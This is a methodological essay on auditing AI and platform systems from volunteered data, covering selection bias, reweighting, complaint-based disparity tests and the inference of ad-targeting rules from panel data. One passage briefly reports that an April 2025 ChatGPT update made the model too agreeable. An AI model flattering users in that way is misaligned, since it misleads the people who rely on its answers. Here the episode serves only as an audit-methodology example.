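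People who join may still hold records back. In the German study, 40 of the 297 donors deleted something before submitting their data. They mostly removed comments, searches and the names of accounts they followed, and nobody removed their TikTok viewing history. Those who edited their Facebook records deleted, on average, about 80% of the entries in the categories they edited. Across both rounds, donors who deleted records were about 31 on average, compared with 38 for other donors. An audit of what TikTok shows people would have lost little, but an audit of how a platform responds to sensitive searches might have lost the records it needed most. Selection is stronger still in collections of chats that users made public. *ShareChat* (2025), one such dataset, warns that people probably share the conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

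When a scheme collects only ratings or complaints, whether a user reports an interaction depends partly on how it went. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google's developers, who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on similar ratings of Anthropic's Claude, cautions that these ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations.

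Many problems never produce a report. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), an incident reaches a public database only if someone notices the harm, recognizes that an AI system caused it, keeps a record and reports it, and the report is then added to the database. In the paper's example, a credit-scoring model penalizes people in certain postcodes, but no single applicant has the money to pursue the harm and no journalist covers it. People often don't notice hidden differences in price, and correcting a set of complaints can't recover a problem that nobody noticed.

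Complete histories avoid some of this bias, because the auditor can look for the behavior in every conversation. Nam and colleagues used a language model to find frustration or satisfaction in the developers' follow-up messages. It found one or the other in about 8% of turns, over 13 times as many as had ratings, and negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The model's labels matched human judgments 75% of the time. But developers may also have received bad answers in turns where they expressed neither.

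### Reweighting a panel

Suppose that 80% of a panel are heavy users of a chatbot and 20% are light users, and that each person donates one randomly chosen chat. The chatbot recommends a product nobody asked about in 10% of the heavy users' chats and 2% of the light users' chats. The rate in the panel is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

If only 30% of all users are heavy users, the auditor replaces the panel's shares with the population's:

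0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

Survey researchers call this post-stratification. It gives each heavy user a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and each light user a weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The result depends heavily on a small number of light users, so a panel of 1,000 people would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 720 users chosen at random.

The auditor also has to decide whether the rate should describe the average user or the average chat. The 4.4% is the rate for the average user. If heavy users chat ten times as often as light users, they produce 81% of all chats, and the recommendation appears in about 8.5% of chats. The unweighted estimate of 8.4% happens to be close to that per-chat rate.

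Reweighting works if the panelists in each group have the same rate as the people in that group who didn't join. Dividing users more finely, for example by age and subscription as well as use, can make this more plausible, but every group needs enough panelists and a known share of the population.

The auditor also needs to know something about the people who refused. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends combining a request for records with a questionnaire, so that researchers can compare donors with people who answer the questions but don't share their records. Sehgal and colleagues could make a similar comparison in their study of AI use on Prolific, because everyone they asked for Prolific records had already donated a ChatGPT history. Those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison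 leaves out anyone unwilling to donate a ChatGPT history.

Weighting by age, sex and similar traits often doesn't fully correct for who takes part. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) compared surveys of volunteers with surveys of random samples. The volunteers were less healthy and used more health services. After weighting by standard demographics, 36% of the differences from one random-sample survey were still statistically significant, as were 50% of the differences from another. For an auditor, how people use a system probably matters more than most demographics, but auditors seldom know how use is distributed in the whole population.

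### When the outcome brings people in

Now suppose that users who received a product recommendation are three times as likely to join the panel as those who didn't. If the true rate in a group is q and affected people are κ times as likely to join, the rate in the panel is

κq / (κq + 1 − q).

With κ = 3, the heavy users' rate rises from 10% to 25%, and the light users' rate from 2% to 5.8%. Reweighting to the population shares gives 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5.8% ≈ 11.5%, still far above the true 4.4%. Reweighting corrects the mix of heavy and light users, but it can't correct for unrepresentative panelists within each group.

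An auditor who knew κ could reverse the calculation, but an auditor can't determine κ from the panel alone. A rate of 25% among heavy users fits a true rate of 25% with κ = 1, 10% with κ = 3, or 3.2% with κ = 10. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would only make the 25% estimate more precise.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) show how badly weighting can perform in a simulation in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored, of which 62.5% counted as good, and sorted them into 18 topics. They then generated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, with a different ratio for each topic.

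Only 26% of the ratings were positive, 36 percentage points below the true share of good answers. Weighting each topic by its response rate gave 38%, which was 25 points too low. More complex statistical models were off by 22 to 33 points, and one gave an overestimate of 85%. For each topic, the data contain only two numbers, the total ratings and the positive ratings, but there are three unknowns: the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users.

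The model that did best started from the rough assumptions that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with some room for error in both figures. Its estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

Morandi and Viswanathan's claim that a company can read such figures off its feedback dashboard without checking any answers seems too optimistic. A dashboard shows how many ratings were negative, but a high number could mean that many answers were bad or that annoyed users are especially likely to click. To tell these apart, someone has to check answers that nobody rated. Wrong assumptions can also make this model less accurate than the raw average. When the simulated users responded equally often whether satisfied or not, the model was off by 12.5 points and the raw average by 2.5.

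An auditor who assumes nothing about the missing people can calculate only the widest possible range. If 150 of 1,000 invited users donate data and 30 of them saw the behavior, the rate among all 1,000 is between 3%, if none of the others saw it, and 88%, if all of them did. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests applying bounds of this type, which the economist Charles Manski developed, to databases of AI incidents. The bounds widen as the share of missing cases grows.

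Economists also use the Heckman selection model, which *The Rise of AI Companions* applied to its donated chats. The model estimates the chance of donating and the outcome together, so it can account for unrecorded traits that affect both. It is most convincing when some factor affects who donates but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. An auditor could create such a factor by offering randomly chosen people a larger payment for donating.

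### Comparing shares of reports with shares of users

Complaints can't easily show how common a fault is, but under weaker assumptions they can show that one group suffers it more than average. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the users.

Let R mean that a user files a report, Y that the user really suffered the harm, and G that the user belongs to the group. The report-to-incidence ratio is the number of reports per case of harm, for all users and for the group:

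ρ = P(R) / P(Y)  and  ρ_G = P(R | G) / P(Y | G).

All reports count toward these ratios, including false ones. The quantity of interest is the group's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate:

RR = P(Y | G) / P(Y).

The auditor can observe the group's share of reports, P(G | R), and must know its share of users, P(G). By Bayes' rule,

P(G | R) / P(G) = P(R | G) / P(R).

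Since P(R | G) = ρ_G × P(Y | G) and P(R) = ρ × P(Y), this becomes

share of reports / share of users = (ρ_G / ρ) × RR.

A group can therefore be over-represented among the reports because it suffers more harm, because it files more reports per case, or both. If the auditor is willing to assume that ρ_G is at most b times ρ, then

RR ≥ (share of reports / share of users) / b.

For example, suppose people over 60 are 20% of an app's users and file 38% of the reports. Their share of the reports is 38 / 20 = 1.9 times their share of the users. If they file at most 1.5 times as many reports per case of harm as the average user, they suffer the harm at least 1.9 / 1.5 ≈ 1.27 times as often as average. If they might file 1.9 times as many reports per case of harm, the reports are no longer evidence that they suffer more harm than average.

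The method works for any group that an auditor can define and count, such as everyone using one version of an app.

A second formula gives the absolute rate of harm in the group, but it requires more knowledge. The auditor has to say how often members who suffered the harm file reports, and how often members who didn't do so, each as a multiple of the average reporting rate in the whole population. Calling these multiples T and F, with T larger than F,

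P(Y | G) = (share of reports / share of users − F) / (T − F).

In an example from Dai and colleagues, the ratio of shares is 1.5, F = 1 and T = 2, so half the group suffered the harm. But if harm is rare and most reports are genuine, people who suffered it will report far more than twice as often as the average user. With T = 20, the same ratio means that only 2.6% of the group suffered the harm. For most audits of commercial systems, the relative risk is safer to report than the absolute rate.

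### The vaccine and mortgage tests

To see how many reports the method needs, Dai and colleagues applied it to two cases in which later research had found a disparity. The auditor sets a threshold β and tests whether each group's true ratio of shares is above it. One version is a betting test, which remains valid when the auditor checks after every report. They also tried two versions based on the z-test, a standard test for proportions, one of which relies on a large-sample approximation. All the versions allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm and corrected for the number of groups.

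The vaccine test used US reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, in the order officials received them, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. The approximate z-test flagged the young men after 34 reports, and the exact one after 69.

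This is impressively quick, but the test was simpler than real monitoring would be. It examined only reports of heart inflammation, so someone would already have had to suspect that side effect. The government data also didn't give vaccination rates by age and sex together, so Dai and colleagues multiplied the share for each age group by the share for each sex. A real monitoring scheme would have had to keep updating the shares, because younger people were becoming eligible for vaccination that spring.

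The mortgage test was harder. It used 2019 data on applications to three large US lenders and defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Such a refusal isn't necessarily unfair, since lenders also consider other things. There were 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age. No applicants had filed reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated them in three ways. In the first simulation, everyone who was refused a loan complained. In the second, the chance of complaining rose from 10% to 90% as the applicant's debt-to-income ratio got healthier, and in the third it fell from 90% to 10%.

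The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. The relative risk is the true value for the first group the test flagged.

| Who complains most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy debt ratios | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
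| Applicants with poor debt ratios | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The alarm came soonest when the complaints were least reliable, but the groups flagged in that case were somewhat less badly affected. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed by a factor of 11 to 26, and one of the 100 runs in the top row hadn't finished after 40,000 reports. The approximate z-test was faster but could be badly wrong. With β = 1.6 and complaints mainly from applicants with poor debt ratios, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

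Most volunteer projects can't collect enough reports to use the higher thresholds. Mozilla's first RegretsReporter study collected only 3,362. With β = 1.2, a few hundred reports may be enough, but a group that reports 20% more readily than average could trigger an alarm without suffering any extra harm. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it as reports accumulate, which is statistically valid.

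### What reports alone cannot check

The bound on relative risk depends on the group's true share of users. If people over 60 actually make up 25% of users in the earlier example, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 38 / 25 = 1.52, and the bound falls from 1.27 to 1.01. Companies seldom publish these shares, and census figures describe the general public rather than a product's users.

An auditor should also check how much each group uses the system. For example, people over 60 could be 20% of the users but have 38% of the conversations. They would then suffer more harm per person, as the bound implies, even if the system treated each of their conversations like anyone else's. To investigate the policy, the auditor should compare each group's share of reports with its share of conversations.

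The limit b on differences in reporting is even harder to establish. In the mortgage simulations, at least one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per case as average when applicants with poor debt ratios complained most, and 2.3 times as many when everyone complained. An auditor who assumed b = 1.5 would have set the limit too low for those groups. The groups that the betting test flagged were worse off on average, but that limit didn't guarantee it.

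To support a value of b, the auditor could ask a random sample of users from each group whether they had the problem and whether they reported it. If 12% of affected older users and 10% of all affected users say they filed a report, and false reports are rare, b = 1.5 looks cautious. A survey won't help with a problem users can't see, so the auditor would have to examine their records instead. If nobody can defend a particular b, the auditor can publish the value at which the finding disappears, here 1.9, and let readers judge whether such a large difference in reporting is likely.

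A relative risk above 1 doesn't show that the system responds to group membership. Older users might have older phones, and the fault might affect only those phones.

### Mistaken reports, campaigns and press coverage

Some reports are wrong because the user misunderstood what happened. Honest mistakes usually arrive at a steady pace and in varied wording, so the auditor may see nothing unusual in the dates or text. The auditor can find them by checking a random sample of reports against transcripts or other records. Suppose there are 500 reports, 190 of them from people over 60, and the auditor confirms 70% of the sampled reports from that group and 90% of the rest. Applying those rates to all 500 leaves about 412 reports, of which 133, or 32%, are from people over 60, and reduces the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6. This check doesn't measure how many people had the problem but didn't report it.

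A report can also be accurate but unrepresentative of ordinary use. When an update made ChatGPT too agreeable in April 2025, some users invented absurd or dangerous prompts to see how far it would go, as Dai and colleagues describe in their proposal for permanent reporting schemes. These conversations are good evidence of what the model could do, but not of what people normally saw. A field in each report for the purpose of the conversation would help separate such tests from ordinary use.

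The same proposal warns of campaigns like "review bombing", in which many people coordinate to post hostile reviews. A campaign tends to produce a burst of reports from new accounts, often with similar wording and few transcripts. Even a small campaign can create a disparity. If 100 of the 190 reports from older users came from a campaign, removing them would leave 90 of 400, and the ratio would drop from 1.9 to about 1.1. But a union or an online forum may also encourage people with a real problem to report it, so auditors shouldn't delete a burst just because someone organized it. They can count each person once, ask for records, and publish the result with and without the burst.

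Paying people for their observations also creates a risk that some will invent them or let a chatbot write them. In the Prolific study, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the submissions written with ChatGPT's help. Excluding them would have reduced the share of such submissions from 1% to 0.4%. Researchers had approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, so checking submissions one at a time evidently caught very little. Sehgal and colleagues recommend also combining signs of poor quality across each worker's submissions, and an auditor could do the same with repeat reporters.

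Press coverage can increase reports without any increase in harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to measure AI incidents for insurers, notes that public attention to AI raises the number of recorded incidents. It suggests that the opposite effect is probably stronger now, because incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Its sources may also include notices from several users about the same incident, and a company that invests in detection will find more cases.

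Publicity distorts the comparison of shares when it reaches one group more than others. If a magazine for retired people writes about the app, older users' share of the reports may jump even though the app hasn't changed. Publicity that makes everyone twice as likely to report doesn't affect the comparison, because ρ and ρ_G both double.

The auditor can look for this by plotting reports by incident date as well as filing date. After an article, many people will report things that happened weeks earlier, whereas a new fault should produce mostly reports of recent incidents. Reports from older users about unrelated problems may also rise if those users learned from the article where to complain. Recording how each reporter heard about the scheme makes both checks easier. Calculating the ratio separately for reports filed before the coverage also helps, if there are enough of them.

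### When to run a random panel as well

An auditor needs representative data, such as data from a randomly recruited panel, to estimate how common a behavior is among all users. A panel is also worth the cost when volunteers probably joined because of the outcome, or when a company could plausibly blame a disparity on differences in reporting.

A small random sample can give a better estimate than a very large group of volunteers. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in India with official records from May to September 2021. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents and overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points, even after weighting. A designed survey of about 2,700 people still overestimated it by 14 points, so careful recruitment doesn't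 guarantee a good estimate.

Random selection also doesn't ensure that the people selected will take part. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) describes a tool for donating WhatsApp data and an attempt to recruit randomly selected donors in one district of Uttar Pradesh, India. Despite offers of relatively large payments, no more than 15% of the people contacted agreed to donate. The paper concludes that such recruitment would require very large resources and still produce a biased sample. In a later survey outside India, 25% of the people approached pledged to donate, though fewer would probably have done so.

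An auditor with little money can send the random sample a short questionnaire about age, use of the system and past problems instead of collecting full histories. This will probably get more responses than a request for private conversations. About 384 randomly chosen users are enough to estimate a 20% share to within four percentage points. In the example of users over 60, a share between 16% and 24% would put the ratio between about 1.6 and 2.4. With b = 1.5, the relative risk would then be at least 1.06.

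Volunteers remain more useful for finding rare or unexpected behavior. A panel of 400 people who each record 50 interactions would capture, on average, only two cases of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000. The auditor can use volunteers' reports to decide what to look for, then use the panel to measure it if it is common enough. Asking panelists whether they have ever filed a report also gives a direct but rough check on b.

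## Recovering a targeting rule from who received what

A weighted panel can show that some people receive an ad more often than others without revealing the rule that selected them. Facebook advertisers can limit an ad to people with certain attributes, such as an interest in both cats and tattoos. Facebook's public ad archive doesn't list those interests, and its explanations to users have often left some out. If enough users share the ads they received and the interests Facebook assigned to them, an auditor can look for the combination that best explains who got the ad. Researchers can test this method by buying ads themselves and comparing the inferred targeting rule with the one they chose.

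### Early tools that used test accounts

The first tools for this purpose used accounts that researchers controlled. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that copies a different random selection of a user's emails into each of several test accounts. If an ad appears in most accounts that contain an email about debt, and almost never in the others, that email probably triggered it.

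Placing emails in accounts at random takes far fewer accounts than testing every combination of emails. Suppose each email goes into half the accounts, and ten accounts see a particular ad. An email unrelated to the ad has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten. With 51 emails, the auditor should expect about 0.05 such coincidences. If the number of emails doubled, one more account that sees the ad would keep the expected number the same. In XRay's tests on Gmail, going from 2 emails to 51 raised the number of accounts needed from 8 to 21.

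To check XRay, its developers bought four Gmail ads aimed at unusual keywords, such as falconry and steampunk, and the tool traced each ad to the right email. It did worse when inputs were similar. When the researchers put three products from each of six categories on Amazon wish lists, XRay found only 30% of the links between products and recommendations, because an account without the product behind a recommendation often contained a similar one that triggered the same recommendation. Keeping similar products together in the same accounts raised the figure to 93%.

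XRay gave no measure of confidence in individual findings. The same group addressed this a year later with *Sunlight* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015), a tool that forms its hypotheses on some accounts, tests them on others and corrects for the number of tests. The test is simple because the researchers assigned the emails at random. For example, suppose each email is in 20% of the accounts, and seven of the ten test accounts that saw an ad contain the email about debt. If the ad were unrelated to that email, the chance of seven or more would be about 0.0009.

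Sunlight's developers placed more than 300 emails in 119 Gmail accounts and collected ads for 33 days, until Google shut down Gmail advertising in November 2014. The tool classified 2,890 of 19,543 ads (15%) as targeted. Some of these were targeted at emails about health, race, religion or money trouble, although Google had ruled out targeting on such topics in a help page. Sunlight could not show whether advertisers or Google's software chose those targets.

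The extra rigor also made Sunlight miss more true links. On recommendations that Amazon and YouTube explained to users, all of Sunlight's findings were correct, but it found only 46% of the true links on Amazon and 52% on YouTube. XRay found 78% and 68%, but made more mistakes.

Both tools used artificial accounts. Lécuyer and colleagues suggested pooling the ads that real users receive instead, partly because a company can't block an audit by disabling legitimate users' accounts. But an auditor can't randomly assign interests to real people, so the pooled data needs a different analysis.

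### Choosing the most likely rule

*Collaborative Ad Transparency* (Gkiouzepi, Andreou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for real users. Each candidate rule is a pair of interests, and a user fits the rule if Facebook lists both for them. Facebook offered advertisers 322 standard interests at the time, giving 322 × 321 / 2 = 51,681 possible pairs.

The method makes two assumptions about delivery:

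- Nobody who fails to fit the rule sees the ad.
- Everyone who fits the rule has the same chance, p, of seeing the ad, whatever happens to other users. This chance depends on the advertiser's budget.

Let n be the number of monitored users who fit a rule, and r the number who saw the ad. If every recipient fits the rule, the probability that exactly these users would see the ad is

L = pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ

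L is the likelihood of the rule, and it equals 0 if even one recipient doesn't fit the rule. The auditor calculates L for each pair and chooses the pair with the highest value. This takes little computing because the auditor only has to consider interests that all the recipients share.

Outsiders rarely know the budget, so they must estimate p. For any given rule, the value that makes the observations most likely is r / n, the share of eligible monitored users who saw the ad. Gkiouzepi and colleagues estimate p with expectation-maximization, a general method for filling in unknown quantities. It starts with a guess for p, uses it to calculate the expected number of eligible people and the expected number who saw the ad, and divides the second number by the first to get a better guess. It repeats these steps until p barely changes.

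Suppose six monitored users saw an ad, and all six fit both rule A and rule B. Rule A fits 12 monitored users and rule B fits 30. The estimates of p are 6/12 and 6/30, so

L(A) = (6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ ≈ 0.00024

L(B) = (6/30)⁶ × (24/30)²⁴ ≈ 0.0000003

Rule A is about 800 times as likely as rule B. If B were the real rule, 24 eligible people would have missed the ad, and the six who got it would fit the much narrower rule A only by an unlikely coincidence.

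When p = r / n, the likelihood always falls as n rises, so the method selects the narrowest rule that fits every recipient. A third rule that fit only 11 monitored users, including all six recipients, would have a higher likelihood than A. With few recipients, many narrow rules fit by chance. Each additional recipient eliminates every pair that includes an interest that person lacks.

### How one missing interest can rule out the true answer

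Suppose A is the real rule, but the records omit one recipient's interest. A then appears to fit only five of the six recipients, so its likelihood drops from 0.00024 to zero, below B's. Adding more users to the panel can't raise it again.

XRay was more forgiving, because its formula allowed a small chance that an account would see an ad without containing the input behind it. An auditor could do the same for a panel. Suppose the panel has 100 people and the auditor sets this chance at 1%, which was XRay's starting value. The records now show that A fits 11 people, five of whom saw the ad, and that one of the other 89 saw it too. The likelihoods become

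L(A) = (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ × 0.01 × 0.99⁸⁸ ≈ 0.0000021

L(B) = (6/30)⁶ × (24/30)²⁴ × 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.00000015

A is ahead again, by a factor of about 14. Gkiouzepi and colleagues mention this extension but did not test it. It also keeps more wrong rules under consideration, so the auditor would probably need more recipients to reach the same confidence.

### The field test in Brazil

Gkiouzepi and colleagues recruited volunteers in Brazil around the 2018 presidential election, mainly through articles in the news media. A browser extension recorded the ads that 420 active users received on Facebook. Every two days, it also saved the page where Facebook listed the interests it had inferred for each user. The researchers then bought ads aimed at pairs of interests. The ads showed landscapes and suggested a vacation in Saarbrücken, Germany.

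Of the 79 campaigns that reached at least one monitored user, 45 reached at least three. The method identified the exact pair in 17 of those 45. All 17 were among the 26 campaigns that reached ten or more monitored users, so its accuracy in that group was 65%.

This is a good result given how many pairs the method had to choose from. For example, the ad aimed at people interested in cats and tattoos reached 17 monitored users, who shared enough interests to leave 861 candidate pairs, and the method picked the right one. In all nine failures with ten or more recipients, the method still identified one of the two real interests. In one case, it inferred "retail and pop music" when the real pair was "retail and photography".

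But the test was easier than a real audit. An affordable campaign would normally reach very few of the 420 volunteers, so for 29 of the 45 campaigns the researchers uploaded the volunteers' email addresses and had Facebook show the ad only to them. All 17 successes came from these campaigns, which reached a median of 27 monitored users. The other 16 campaigns targeted people in Belo Horizonte without the email list. They reached a median of four monitored users, and the method failed every time. In one of them, the three recipients shared 138 interests, which left 9,428 candidate pairs.

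The 45 campaigns produced 1,021 cases of a monitored user receiving an ad, and in 86 of them the user's record lacked at least one of the interests the ad targeted. Gkiouzepi and colleagues thought that Facebook's page had been incomplete or that the extension had missed a change, so they added the missing interests by hand. They could do this only because they already knew which interests each ad targeted. Eleven of the 17 successful campaigns needed these additions. Without them, the true pair would have had a likelihood of zero in those campaigns, so an outsider with the same records would have identified only about six of the 26 pairs.

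Gkiouzepi and colleagues believe the repairs had little effect, because the field results were consistent with their simulations. I would find this convincing if the simulated records had gaps too, but they were complete.

The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well the method handles missing interests. The results for campaigns with clean records are more encouraging. Seven of the 26 campaigns needed no repairs, and the method got six of those right. Seven is a small sample, but the result suggests that poor records were a bigger obstacle than the inference itself.

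Keeping accurate records of interests is hard because Facebook constantly revises them. Over 20 weeks, it added an average of 61 interests to each volunteer's profile and deleted 64. The researchers counted every interest that appeared during the study. This leaves fewer gaps in the records, but it keeps outdated interests and makes the volunteers look more alike than they were.

### How many people the panel needs

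Buying enough ads to test the method under many conditions would have cost too much, so Gkiouzepi and colleagues used simulations. They created a million artificial users in whom each pair of interests was about as common as Facebook's tool for advertisers reported. They simulated campaigns with 1,000 different pairs, many budgets and panels of 150 to 3,000 people, and gave every eligible user the same chance of seeing the ad.

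The number of recipients in the panel mattered most. When at least ten people in a panel of 700 received the ad, the method found the right pair 97% of the time, but with only a few recipients it almost never did. Not knowing the advertiser's budget made little difference.

The researchers also simulated the 26 field campaigns that had reached ten or more monitored users. Accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 65% in the field. Much of the gap came from the panel's skew toward people with long lists of interests. When the researchers gave the artificial users the same skew, accuracy fell to 73.8%. The table shows averages over the 26 campaigns.

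| | Interests of the median panel member | Interests that all recipients shared | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with typical Facebook users | 87 | 4 | 86.1% |
| Simulation with the panel's skew | 135 | 20 | 73.8% |
| Field test | 137 | 33 | 65.4% |

People with many interests tend to have more of them in common, which leaves more possible rules. Four shared interests make only six pairs, while 33 make 528. Recruiting people with shorter lists of interests would help, but weighting the panel wouldn't, because giving a recipient more weight doesn't rule out any more pairs.

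The panel doesn't have to grow with the population. The expected number of recipients in a representative panel is

panel size × share of the population that sees the ad

and the size of the population doesn't appear in this formula. To expect ten recipients, an auditor needs 200 people for an ad that reaches 5% of the population, 1,000 for one that reaches 1% and 10,000 for one that reaches 0.1%. However, a campaign with a fixed budget reaches a smaller share of a larger country, so finding that campaign's rule would take a larger panel there.

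Gkiouzepi and colleagues report that a panel of 700 gave an average accuracy of over 75% for campaigns that reached at least 0.5% of the population. They estimate that such a campaign would cost about €1,330 in France. But this average includes much larger campaigns. One that reached exactly 0.5% of the population would reach only three or four people in the panel, too few for a reliable answer.

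They expect the method to fail mainly on campaigns that reach a small part of a small group, and they think most of these are advertisers' trial runs. Some may be, but these campaigns would be especially important to an auditor looking for ads that exploit a small, vulnerable group.

### When the platform chooses who sees the ad

Platforms don't give every eligible person the same chance of seeing an ad, because they try to pick the people most likely to respond and because other advertisers compete for the same people. These uneven chances mislead the method only if they result in all the recipients sharing another interest, which becomes less likely as the number of recipients grows. If they do all share one, the method can infer the wrong targeting rule with high confidence.

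Suppose an advertiser targets people interested in cooking and music, and 60 panel members fit. The platform shows the ad to ten of them, all of whom also like football, because its software predicts that football fans will click. If only 25 panel members like both cooking and football, an auditor trying to infer the advertiser's rule would find that pair about 27,000 times as likely as the real one. The auditor would be right that the recipients shared those interests, but would attribute the platform's choice to the advertiser. Buying pairs of ads that differ in one detail can help separate the advertiser's targeting from the platform's choices.

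Gkiouzepi and colleagues argue that optimization had a limited effect in their field test. After they copied the panel's skew, the remaining gap between 73.8% and 65% was small enough to be chance (p = 0.22). But with only 26 campaigns, they could have missed a fairly large effect. They also bid €10 to €40 per thousand views, compared with an average of about €7, to beat competing advertisers, and their ads showed a generic landscape, which gives the software little basis for selecting one kind of person. An ordinary ad for a gym or a loan would probably produce a stronger skew.

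Platforms have also taken over more of the targeting since then. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi et al., 2026) studied the reasons four platforms gave German users for showing them ads. On Instagram, a third of the reasons concerned the user's behavior or interests, but Instagram attributed 97% of those to its own inferences and 3% to the advertiser's choices. Many campaigns may therefore have no pair of advertiser-chosen interests to recover.

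Benzaamia and colleagues also bought a YouTube campaign in which they chose only the country, France, and let Google's software find the audience. Google's public archive nevertheless listed demographic information and "contextual signals" among the advertiser's criteria. If the software used them, an auditor trying to explain who saw the ad would have to infer Google's rule, which could depend on far more than two attributes.

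### Longer rules and unrecorded attributes

With 322 interests, there are about 5.5 million sets of three, but the method has to consider only the interests that all recipients share. Gkiouzepi and colleagues therefore expect that longer rules would not reduce accuracy drastically. However, they tested only pairs, and the preference for narrow rules creates another difficulty when the auditor doesn't know how long the real rule is.

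In the earlier example, rule A fits 12 people, six of whom saw the ad. Suppose nine of the 12 also like travel, including all six recipients. Adding travel to the rule makes the observed results about 13 times as likely, even if the advertiser never chose travel. An auditor comparing rules of different lengths therefore has to penalize the longer ones or test them on a held-out sample.

The method fails in a different way when a rule offers alternatives. If an advertiser targets people who like tennis or golf, some recipients will like only tennis and others only golf. The method discards both interests because neither is common to all recipients. Sunlight has the opposite limitation, since it can detect "tennis or golf" but not "tennis and golf".

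*Web Transparency for Complex Targeting* (Ducoffe, Lécuyer and colleagues, 2015) proved that an auditor can in principle recover rules that combine both forms, using a number of observations that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. This requires that people who fit the rule be sufficiently more likely to see the ad than people who don't. Complex targeting is also easier to conceal. An advertiser could hide a rule by also showing the ad to many people who don't fit it, though this would make the targeting less effective.

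The method can't find a criterion that nobody recorded. Advertisers can target people who visited their website, for example, or people who resemble their existing customers. If the recipients of such an ad share at least two interests, the method will still return a pair. To guard against this, researchers can draw random groups of panel members, each as large as the group of recipients, and check how often some pair fits a random group just as narrowly. If this happens often, the inferred pair means little. A pair that passes the test may still only be correlated with the real criterion.

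Even the correct pair may be a proxy for something else. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), mainstream advertisers use proxies to get around Facebook's limits on targeting. An auditor who recovers the interests an advertiser selected would still need to find out whom the advertiser meant to reach.

Some later research runs the inference in the other direction, from the ads to the people who see them. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) shows that language models can infer private attributes from the ads a person sees, even over a short period. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) uses artificial users to study what an advertiser could learn about people who interact with its ads. Both papers matter to anyone who runs a volunteer panel, although neither tests the 2023 method on a new one. Deleting the volunteers' lists of interests would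 not make the remaining records anonymous, because the ads alone can reveal a good deal about the people who received them.

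## Separating the system's choices from the users' choices

An advertiser sets a targeting rule before anyone sees the ad, but a feed keeps changing in response to what its reader does. People who click on football posts are shown more of them. Pooled feeds therefore reflect both users' tastes and the system's policy, and would even if every user had agreed to take part.

Suppose a video site ignores age. It fills 40% of the feed with football for anyone who clicked on a football video the day before, and 10% for everyone else. If half of the younger users clicked and a fifth of the older ones did, football makes up

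0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

of the younger users' feeds and

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

of the older users' feeds. The pool would show a difference of nine percentage points between the age groups, although the policy doesn't use age. Statisticians call this confounding: the clicking differs between the groups and also affects the result.

One remedy is to compare younger and older people who made the same clicks. This works here because the site's system reacts only to yesterday's clicks. On a real site, the records may omit things the system reacts to, such as how long someone paused over a post. Clicks also depend partly on what the system showed people. If two people have identical tastes but only one happens to see and click on a football video on the first day, their feeds may look nothing alike a month later. An auditor who treats clicks as a measure of taste would attribute the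 whole difference to the users.

An auditor can avoid much of this by taking some of the choices away from users.

### Bots that copy a person and then stop

Critics of YouTube have long suspected that its recommendations lead people toward extreme videos. Watch histories can't settle this, because they omit recommendations the user ignored. Bots that click on whatever YouTube recommends don't settle it either. If such a bot ends up watching partisan videos, the recommendations have made things worse only if a similar user, choosing freely, would have watched less partisan ones.

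Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, set up that comparison. They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans and picked 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long. Far-right viewers supplied 93 of these and centrists 32. (Only about 1% of the histories in the larger sample were mainly far-right, so a random selection would have included one or two.)

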